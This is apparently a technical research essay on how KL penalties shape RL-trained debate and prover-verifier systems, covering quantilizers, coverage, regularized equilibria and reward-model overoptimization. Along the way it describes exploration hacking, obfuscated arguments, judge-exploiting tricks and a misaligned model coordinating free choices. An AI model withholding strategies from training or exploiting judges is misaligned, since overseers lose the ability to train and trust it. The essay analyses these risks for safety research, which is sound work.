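One can cap the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for every response instead of capping an average. A quantilizer does this. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. A quantilizer takes a distribution of actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction f. It never makes any action more than 1/f times as likely as it was.

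The cap also limits the expected harm from outcomes that the utility function leaves out. If actions have an unknown, nonnegative cost, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the original distribution. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way. Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee with a factor of n. A cap on average KL gives no such guarantee, because a policy within 2 nats of the original can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 18%.

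Exact conditioning on a judge's verdict is a quantilizer with f equal to the acceptance rate A. If the judge accepts 12% of responses, conditioning makes harm at most 8.3 times as likely as under the pretrained model. If the judge accepts one in a million, the bound rises to a million times as likely, so the guarantee is almost useless.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the idea to text models by drawing several samples and returning the best. A single sample from a model of good people is no more capable than a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, and a ratio cap doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes because both are rare. According to MIRI, quantilizers also depend heavily on the choice of distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. For example, in a ten-turn debate with a separate cap of 10 on each turn,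 the ratio for the whole transcript can reach ten billion.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study a limit between these two. Their algorithm draws candidates and accepts them at random in a way that penalizes the average of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), whereas a KL penalty applies to the average of its logarithm. Capping the average ratio at 7.4 (e²) lets a one-in-a-million strategy reach a probability of 0.25%, compared with 18% under an average KL cap of 2 nats and 0.0007% if the ratio is capped at 7.4 for every response. On grade-school math problems with an imperfect reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of their method levelled off.

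They also prove that a scorer is least able to assess rare strategies. Suppose a judge's scores have a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the reference policy's own responses. Their lower bound implies that, for a strategy with base probability one in 10,000, no selection method can guarantee a reward within 0.25 of what the strategy would earn. The judge could be badly wrong about all such responses and still have that small average error.

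### Long transcripts

The KL divergence of a whole transcript is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Training logs often show the divergence per token, which can look negligible even when the total is large. For example, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to raise a strategy's probability from one in a million to 76%.

A policy can also use this total unevenly. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the network's design kept the KL divergence for the whole conversation within a fixed budget. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty message from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so mutual silence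 reliably earned reward. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After those, even the original model would most likely continue with silence, so further silence added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (e¹⁰) looks like this. The base model gave silence a higher probability than it has among real teachers, because a predictor with limited data can't rule out simple patterns. The KL penalty measures distance from the model's estimate of human behavior, not from actual human behavior. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget.

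These results come from three usable runs at each budget, with a model from 2023. The accompanying theorem is about an idealized Bayesian predictor that no one can build. It shows that after some simple event that has never happened before, a policy can get nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way. In debate, the equivalent worry is that a debater changes its manner in the opening sentence, for example by adopting the voice of a famous expert. The debater incurs the KL penalty for this change once and benefits from it for the rest of the transcript.

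### Averages over prompts

Budgets usually average over prompts too. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the standard constraint that the KL divergence, averaged over prompts, must not exceed K. With an average budget of 0.1 nats, a policy can match the reference policy on most prompts and diverge by 13.8 nats on one prompt in 138. That is enough for it to always use a strategy on those prompts that the reference policy uses one time in a million. The optimizer diverges most on the prompts where each nat adds the most reward, and those may be the prompts on which the judge is easiest to mislead. A trainer should therefore check the largest divergences on individual prompts as well as the mean.

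### Role prompts and a moving reference

A prompt can change the prior without using any of the KL budget if the reference model gets the same prompt. Suppose a model checks whether a cubic has three real roots in one response out of 10,000, and an instruction to test every existence claim raises this to one in ten. If the reference model also gets the instruction, the KL needed to always make the check falls from 9.2 nats to 2.3. If it doesn't, the penalty also counts the change caused by the instruction. An instruction to win by any means reduces the KL needed for tricks in the same way, so the calculation should include role prompts.

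Some trainers periodically replace the reference policy with the latest trained policy. Each round then multiplies the new reference by exp(r/β). If the reward r stays the same, k rounds give

π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β), up to rescaling

This is the target of a single round with coefficient β/k. In one example, β is 0.2 and a one-in-a-million strategy always scores 1 while everything else scores 0.

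| Round | Probability of the strategy | KL from this round's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |

The KL divergences reported for the three rounds sum to about 2.5 nats, but the final policy is 10 nats from the original model. Divergences between successive policies don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last, so only a comparison with the original model shows how far the policy has moved.

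In a game, the reward changes as the opponent changes, and the rewards add up over successive rounds. After k rounds, a trick that works on every opponent has gained k factors of exp(1/β), compared with one factor for a trick that works on a single opponent. This compounding doesn't occur in the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues, because the provers return to their initial weights every round.

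### The strategy has to turn up in a sample

These calculations describe the optimum. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using responses it has just sampled, so a strategy that never appears earns no reward, and nothing pushes its probability up directly. Suppose a run has 100 steps of 512 debates each. A strategy with a probability of one in a million has about a 5% chance of appearing even once, if its probability doesn't change during the run. For the nonsense response with base probability 10⁻⁹, the chance is about 0.005%. In practice, this is often why such a response stays out of the trained policy, even when the target distribution consists mostly of it.

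Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of what sampling can find. Take a desired distribution of responses, such as correct proofs, and a pretrained model. The coverage profile at N is the fraction of desired responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than they should be. They prove that a small fraction is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. The KL divergence is the mean of the log-ratio between the two distributions, while the coverage profile describes its tail. The mean restricts the tail only weakly:

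coverage profile at N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

The policy that uses 2 nats to choose a one-in-a-million strategy 18% of the time comes very close to this limit. At N = 178,000, the bound is 18%.

The checkpoint with the lowest loss may be a poor starting model for debaters or provers that need to find rare arguments. In a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success with many samples. Chen and colleagues leave open the minimum requirement for reinforcement learning, as opposed to best-of-N.

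Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of responses the judge has to score during exploration from the number the model has to generate. They study a simplified class of policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. An algorithm that selects informative responses can keep the number scored small even if the starting model almost never writes good ones. But the number generated still grows roughly with the largest ratio between the target's and the reference policy's probabilities. With bounded rewards, that ratio is at most exp(Rmax/β), where Rmax is the highest reward. A smaller β thus makes rarer strategies worth having, but finding them takes exponentially more samples. The number of samples is roughly the exponential of the strategy's KL penalty in nats, so a strategy with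 a penalty of 13.8 nats takes about a million samples.

The same exponential limits sampling from the target without training. The method in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The distribution of the pick approaches the fixed-β target as n grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees that about 350 draws come within 0.1 nats of the target at β = 0.2. At the β that gives a one-in-a-million strategy even odds, the same guarantee takes 2.4 million draws.

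Exploring step by step can take much less compute than sampling whole responses. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will write a complete, correct proof about once in a million attempts. If a checker can confirm each step and the model can resume from the last correct one, it needs about 40 single-step attempts on average. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result, in which coverage of single tokens replaces coverage of whole responses, under further assumptions about what the policy can represent.

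### What happened when researchers varied the prior

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of the starting probability. They rewarded models for producing one film quotation and gave no reward for near misses. A model that produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that started at 0.3% barely improved. A model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples still never produced it after training.

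A graded reward changed this. With responses scored by how closely they resembled the quotation, the model that started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. Another model started at 4% on a competition mathematics problem. It reached 10% with a reward for the final answer alone, and 92% when a second model gave partial credit for five intermediate results. A copy that had first been trained to avoid the correct answer stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although it earned more of that credit over time.

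Starting rates of 3.5% and 4% led to very different results on the two tasks, so these numbers don't establish a universal threshold. The 0% in mathematics also comes from 128 samples, too few to exclude a true rate of one or two percent. But the experiments do show that partial credit can lead a policy to responses it would almost never have sampled in full. Partial credit also changes the target distribution, because partial successes now earn reward. Researchers dispute more broadly whether ordinary training takes models beyond what their starting model could do.

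A judge that votes eight times already gives partial credit. A critic that wins two of the eight votes gets some reward for an objection that isn't yet decisive, and later samples can improve on it. The critic gets the same reward for a trick that wins two votes.

### Honest arguments, sophistry, tangles and nonsense

Suppose the reference policy has a 0.10 probability of writing a clear, honest argument that could persuade the judge, and a 0.02 probability of writing fluent sophistry that could do so. One response in 10,000 is an argument too tangled for the judge to check, and one in a billion is a nonsense string that exploits a flaw in the judge. Responses that succeed score 1, all others score 0, and β is 0.1. The target distribution then depends on which of these four kinds of response succeed on a given question.

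| What succeeds with the judge | Clear and honest | Fluent sophistry | Too tangled to check | Nonsense exploit | Losing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 83% | 17% | 0.08% | <0.001% | 0.03% |
| All except honest arguments | 0% | 99% | 0.5% | <0.001% | 0.2% |
| Only tangles and nonsense | 0% | 0% | 69% | <0.001% | 31% |
| Only nonsense | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.002% | >99.9% |

When honest arguments persuade the judge, the prior keeps them ahead, and the main danger is sophistry, which needs no rare discovery. When the true answer is hard to explain, sophistry gets nearly all the probability. A critic that learns to expose sophistry removes it from the target, but if honest arguments still fail, tangled ones replace it, even though they started out 200 times rarer. The nonsense exploit stays negligible in every row because the score is capped and β is large enough. At β = 0.04,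 it would get over 98% of the probability in the last row.

An honest refutation can be rare too. If only one critique in a million identifies the error in a proof, the target distribution at β = 0.1 would produce such a critique only 2% of the time, even if it always won and nothing else did. Lowering β enough to make it common would do the same for equally rare tricks that win as often. A better prompt or a graded reward for partial objections can favour the refutation without making the tricks more likely.

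These base probabilities are invented, but a trainer can estimate real ones before the run. If experts find no tangled arguments among 30,000 reference samples, the true rate is probably below one in 10,000. Sampling can't measure a rate of one in a billion, but if the trainer already knows a particular exploit string, one pass of the reference model over it gives its log-probability, and therefore how many nats of the KL budget it would use.

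## Solve the game when both players are held to a prior

How well an argument does with the judge depends on who argues against it. If the critic trains too, each update to the critic changes the rewards of the proposer's arguments, which changes the proposer's target distribution. Updates to the proposer change the critic's target in the same way. Training can settle only at a pair of policies where each is the target distribution given the other.

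### Two posteriors that depend on each other

Let w(y, z) be the average share of votes that the proposer wins when it writes y and the critic responds with z. The critic gets the rest, 1 − w(y, z). Putting a policy in place of y or z means averaging over that policy's responses. With the same β for both players, the pair has to satisfy

π_P(y) = π_P0(y) · exp( w(y, π_C) / β ) / Z_P

π_C(z) = π_C0(z) · exp( (1 − w(π_P, z)) / β ) / Z_C

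where π_P0 and π_C0 are the two reference policies. Such a pair is a KL-regularized equilibrium. Each policy is still a Bayesian update of that player's own prior, but the update now depends on the opponent. If both priors are uniform, economists call the pair a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from 1995 that describes people who usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

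In a real debate, the critic reads the argument before it responds, so it has a separate posterior for each argument. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) covers games with several moves by requiring that neither player could do better from any point in the game.

### A game between a proposer and a critic

Suppose the proposer either argues honestly or misleads, and the critic either checks the argument carefully or attacks it regardless of its merits. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The proposer's win rates are as follows.

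| | Critic checks | Critic attacks regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Honest proposer | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Misleading proposer | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without penalties, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the proposer is always honest, the critic does best to attack regardless. The proposer then does better by misleading, the critic responds by checking, and the proposer returns to honesty. At the Nash equilibrium, each player mixes its two options so that the other gains nothing by switching. The critic is indifferent when the probability p of honesty satisfies 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.4p + 0.6(1 − p), which gives p = 4/9, or about 0.44. The same calculation for the proposer gives a probability q = 2/9 that the critic checks.

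With penalties, only the differences in reward matter. Honesty wins 0.9q − 0.2 more than misleading does, and checking earns the critic 0.4 − 0.9p more than attacking. The fixed-point equations are therefore

p / (1 − p) = [ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ] · exp( (0.9q − 0.2) / β )

q / (1 − q) = [ q₀ / (1 − q₀) ] · exp( (0.4 − 0.9p) / β )

where p₀ and q₀ are the prior probabilities of honesty and checking. Solving them numerically gives these probabilities of honesty:

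| Prior honesty | Prior checking | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

With a strong KL penalty (β = 0.5), a proposer that starts out honest stays honest, and the critic checks only 30% of the time because there is little dishonesty to catch. With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), most of the advantage of starting honest is lost, and the outcome depends mainly on the rules of the game.

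The critic's prior also affects how often the proposer is honest. At β = 0.05, raising the critic's prior probability of checking from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.11 to the probability of honesty, while the same change in the proposer's prior adds only 0.05. When the penalty is weak, each player mixes mainly in the proportions that keep the other from switching, so the proposer has to be honest more often when the critic is inclined to check. In this game, a developer who plans to use a small β would gain more from starting with a careful critic than with an honest proposer.

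Under better rules, a weak KL penalty makes the proposer more honest. Suppose the judge learns to see through indiscriminate attacks, so that honest arguments win against them with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4. Honesty is then the better choice whatever the critic does. Starting from priors of 0.5, the proposer is honest 72% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.5% of the time at β = 0.05. Lowering β therefore relies on the rules favouring honesty more than the starting model does.

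### Why there is only one equilibrium

Each player loses its own KL penalty, so their payoffs no longer add up to a constant. But the proposer can't affect the critic's penalty, so adding it to the proposer's payoff doesn't change the proposer's best reply. That makes the game zero-sum again. The proposer maximizes, and the critic minimizes,

V(π_P, π_C) = w(π_P, π_C) − β · KL(π_P ‖ π_P0) + β · KL(π_C ‖ π_C0)

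*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the equilibrium's uniqueness to the KL terms, which make the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other. Suppose there were two equilibria. In a zero-sum game, pairing the proposer policy from one with the critic policy from the other also gives an equilibrium, so both proposer policies would be best replies to the same critic. But the formula for the target distribution gives exactly one best reply to each critic, so the two proposer policies are the same. The same argument applies to the critic.

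*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version and gives an algorithm that finds the equilibrium. The proof assumes that the players' interests are strictly opposed apart from the penalties, that both penalties are greater than zero, and that each player can choose any distribution over a finite set of options. It doesn't cover updates to network weights. In debate as Kenton and colleagues run it, one network plays both roles, so an update to the proposer can also change the critic.

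In magnetic mirror descent, each player maximizes its current reward minus two KL penalties. One measures distance from a fixed policy called the magnet, here the reference policy. The other measures distance from the player's latest policy and keeps each step small. If the steps are small enough, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor with each step. In the worked game, that distance is guaranteed to halve about every 2.6 steps at β = 0.5, but only about every 225 steps at β = 0.05. Without any penalty, plain gradient updates cycle or diverge.

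Uniqueness also removes a weakness of Nash equilibria, which can leave a player with no reason to stick to its equilibrium strategy. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which payoffs double when someone plays scissors. At equilibrium, the players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent known to play that way, so a player that moves second loses nothing by leaving the equilibrium and can become easy to exploit. Likewise, a critic facing a proposer that is honest exactly 4/9 of the time gains nothing by checking, but with a KL penalty it has a single best rate of checking.

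### From board games to language models

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) played Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest, with an algorithm called piKL. It gives each player its own penalty for moving away from a network that imitates human players. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much as that network. With 0.001, it scored about 5% more than unpenalized search and also predicted human moves better than that search did. A prior can thus make a player stronger, probably because anticipating other players' moves helps in Diplomacy. They also proved that piKL's average policy stays within a KL divergence of about D/λ from the human-like policy, where D is the largest possible reward and λ is the penalty coefficient.

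Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the two-sided penalty to fine-tuning language models. Two policies each write a response, a preference model estimates which one a person would prefer, and both policies incur a penalty for diverging from the same reference policy. This handles cyclic preferences, where no single response beats all others but a reward model would still have to rank one first. They proved that the game has one equilibrium and gave an algorithm that trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The final policy itself converges to the equilibrium, so nobody has to store and average the earlier ones. After T steps, its divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) nats, so at β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats takes about 8,000 steps.

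Munos and colleagues then tried a neural version on summarization, with a large language model as the judge. They trained one model against a mixture of itself and the starting model, with an eighth of the weight on the starting model. The judge preferred this model to one trained only against itself in 59% of comparisons, and to one trained only against the starting model in 84%. They did not tune the methods separately, so this is modest evidence that an opponent near the prior helps.

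The uniqueness result fails when the players share an interest. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pairs a generator, told at random to give a correct or an incorrect answer, with a discriminator that has to guess which it was told. Both win if the guess is right. Asked where Barack Obama was born, they could agree that "Honolulu" signals a correct answer and "Nairobi" an incorrect one, but the opposite code would work just as well. A KL penalty towards the language model's initial answers favours the first code. On several benchmarks, this let a model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 65 billion, without any further training.

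But the penalty doesn't always eliminate the wrong code. Suppose each player initially follows the sensible code 60% of the time. At their coefficient of 0.1, there is one equilibrium in which both players follow it more than 99% of the time and another in which they follow it 1% of the time. Their algorithm finds the sensible one because it starts from the initial policies. Raising the coefficient to 0.5 leaves a single equilibrium, in which both follow the sensible code 68% of the time. Prover-verifier games have the same problem, since a helpful prover and its verifier both gain when the verifier recognizes a correct solution.

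### What debate theory assumes instead

Debate theory assumes that the debaters find their best strategies, but at a KL-regularized equilibrium a player may forgo some reward. Switching to another strategy s can't improve the player's reward minus penalty, so it can raise the reward by at most β · KL(s ‖ π₀). This is why, at β = 0.1, a critic can leave a decisive refutation almost unused if π₀ gives it a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.01, the critic would forgo at most 0.14 in reward.

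This gap never closes entirely while the reference policy stays fixed. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet leaves some exploitability, and that no convergence results are known for switching the magnet or gradually lowering the penalty. Trainers who replace the reference policy or reduce β in stages therefore have no known guarantee of convergence.

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists as an open problem whether debate has different equilibria under models of bounded rationality other than limits on computation. Debate does have different equilibria when the players are KL-penalized. In the worked game, honesty at equilibrium ranges from 0.51 to 0.91 even though the rules stay the same.

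### The equilibrium claim in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues base theirs on four claims: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game; at any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases; continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low; and a few errors can't cause a disaster in that setting.

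They support the first claim in three steps. A proof should show that debaters of realistic size can play an equilibrium. Diminishing returns from training should show that the policies have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. Finally, the developer has to show that this local equilibrium is a global one. For this last step, they rely on a result that equilibria of small games written out as tables can be computed efficiently, and they acknowledge that this leaves much uncertainty about neural networks.

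Their main concern in the last step is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One test they propose is to freeze the first debater and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward barely drops, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

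A KL penalty complicates this test. In the worked game at β = 0.5, a proposer with an honest prior of 0.9 wins 54% of the time. A critic trained further under the same penalty would gain nothing, because it is already at equilibrium. Without the penalty, it would learn to attack every time, and the proposer's win rate would drop to 42%, even though neither player had hidden anything. To tell exploration hacking from the effect of the penalty, a developer would have to calculate how much reward the players forgo because of the penalty alone.

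### Stability in prover-estimator debate

The second claim in the safety case fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. For example, a debater could claim that a product of two huge primes is itself prime, then divide the possible factors into intervals and say that none contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but the opponent can't tell which interval to challenge.

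*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true, and the prover can't expect to gain by calling any of those estimates too high or too low.

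The estimator can also defeat some sound arguments by doubting every step a little, so an honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, because an error in any step invalidates it.

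The protocol is safe without stability, but it needs stability to be useful. If the prover has only unstable arguments, the estimator can still win, and the protocol then rejects a claim that may be true. Three of the co-authors found an error in the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability.

If the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the decomposition. The expected reward of a prover that is always wrong can be kept close to zero. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed difference between the two is 1/256. At β = 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of honesty by only 1.04, and multiplying them by ten would require β ≈ 0.0017. The actual difference may be larger than the guarantee, but a KL penalty that is mild in ordinary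 debate could outweigh the incentive to be honest in this game.

The theorem also shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists. The proof constructs one with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. KL-penalized training would have to find such an estimator starting from the reference policy, which is easier if that policy already gives sensible probabilities.

### Choices that the reward leaves open

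Even a perfectly judged debate leaves many decisions to the model, since a question can have thousands of correct answers. A misaligned model could use this freedom, for example, to give research advice that is sound piece by piece but all steers researchers away from the same overlooked problem. "Unexploitable search", a proposal by Pfau and Irving that Hilton (2025) lists in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, aims to prevent this with another game. One player secretly chooses a test for harmful outputs, and the other writes an answer. If the test flags the answer, the first player wins only by producing a similarly good answer that passes. With unlimited computing power, the writer's equilibrium strategy is to choose uniformly among all high-reward answers. If every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart that scores about as well, at least half of the writer's answers are harmless.

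Exact conditioning instead keeps the prior's odds between outputs with equal reward. If one in 1,000 of the reference policy's correct programs contains a vulnerability that the judge can't see, the same is true of the target distribution, which is far better than one in two. But if the reference policy is already more likely to produce vulnerable programs than safe ones, no value of β corrects that. The choice of reference policy then matters more than the strength of the penalty, and a model that imitates careful human work may be safer than a more capable one whose behaviour nobody has examined.

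The penalty also discourages a model from coordinating its free choices. Suppose an answer involves 20 choices, each between two options that are equally likely under the prior and earn the same reward. Always following one fixed pattern adds 13.9 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 1.39 at β = 0.1, and earns no extra reward. A pattern that the reference policy already follows adds no divergence, so the penalty gives no protection against it.

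## Set the penalty against the judge's errors

At a KL-regularized equilibrium, each player fits its arguments to what the judge rewards, and the judge is sometimes wrong. A larger penalty β limits how much a player can exploit the judge's errors, but also how much it can improve. The right β depends on whether the judge errs on arguments the reference policy writes often or on ones it almost never writes.

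### Why quality first rises and then falls

Suppose the opponent is fixed and the reference policy writes weak arguments 60% of the time, sound ones 39.9% of the time and a trick 0.1% of the time. The judge never votes for weak arguments, votes for sound ones 80% of the time and always votes for the trick. The target distribution then changes with β as follows.

| β | KL (nats) | Judge's average score | Sound arguments | Trick |
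|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.32 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 97% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 1.27 | 0.82 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.03 | 4.25 | 0.93 | 34% | 66% |
| 0.02 | 6.71 | 1.00 | 2% | 98% |

The judge's score keeps rising, while the share of sound arguments rises and then collapses. At first, training mostly replaces weak arguments with sound ones, which the judge correctly scores higher. Once the weak arguments are gone, the score can only rise further by replacing sound arguments with the trick, which the judge wrongly scores higher than sound arguments.

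Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove in *Goodhart in the Planner* that, in general, lowering β raises true quality exactly when true quality correlates positively with the judge's score among the current policy's responses. In the example, this correlation reaches zero at β ≈ 0.13. Testing the judge on the reference policy's responses would give almost no warning of this, since the correlation there is 0.997.

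Bakshi and Bose study robots that search for the plan a learned scorer rates highest. Harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, although the scorers still matched 75% to 97% of held-out labels. In a drawer-opening task with a scorer trained on human labels, the robot failed all 20 runs under hard search, while a policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in all 10 of its runs.

### The curves of 2022

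Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

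With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the optimization method and on the proxy's size and training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell later. The whole gain is gone at four times the KL of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times (e²) under the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

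Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, true quality rises half as much as the score, so it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, and the policy then learns to write answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

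Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one, but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run earlier. This fits the theory, because the target distribution has the highest possible proxy reward at any given KL, and the objective doesn't include true quality. They warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm also limited the size of each update, which slowed the policy's drift even without an explicit penalty.

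The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy itself on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

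Retraining the proxy on fresh labels during a run should help. If a developer does this k times, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an extra gain of b · d · ln k. They derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances d of successive rounds add up, but did not test it.

### How much KL the training data supports

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The reference policy chooses among the relevant responses without knowing their rewards, so it earns μ on average. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget of K nats.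 The gain over the reference policy is then at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K limits the gain in true reward, R, through a standard inequality. For any t > 0, the trained policy's average of t · (R − μ) is at most K plus the logarithm of the reference policy's average of exp(t · (R − μ)). For normally distributed rewards, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. The gain is therefore at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this bound σ√(2K).

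M limits the policy's expected reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response in the data, and the best of 2pM normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

Increasing the KL budget K beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats can't raise the ceiling on the gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like ln(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limits are ln(6,001) ≈ 8.7 nats and a gain of 4.2σ. With a tenth as many comparisons, the limit on K falls by only 2.3 nats, to 6.4, and the limit on the gain falls to 3.6σ.

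The data support at most 8.7 nats, and possibly much less. To show that the bound has the right form, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair among √(2M) responses, which yields a complete ranking of them. In the example there are about 775 such responses, of which about 7.7 are relevant to a given prompt, and this supports only ln 7.7 ≈ 2.0 nats. For very large datasets the guaranteed gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound, but here the two KL figures differ by a factor of four. Also, p is a stylized parameter for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, and nobody has measured it. If p were 0.001, the maximum would be 6.4 nats.

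For the tests, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. √(ln M) and ln M thus fit almost equally well at that size, but √(ln M) fit better for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held for the smaller two proxies when noise flipped a third of the labels, and for all three when the responses were reweighted by exp(r/β) instead of selected by best-of-n.

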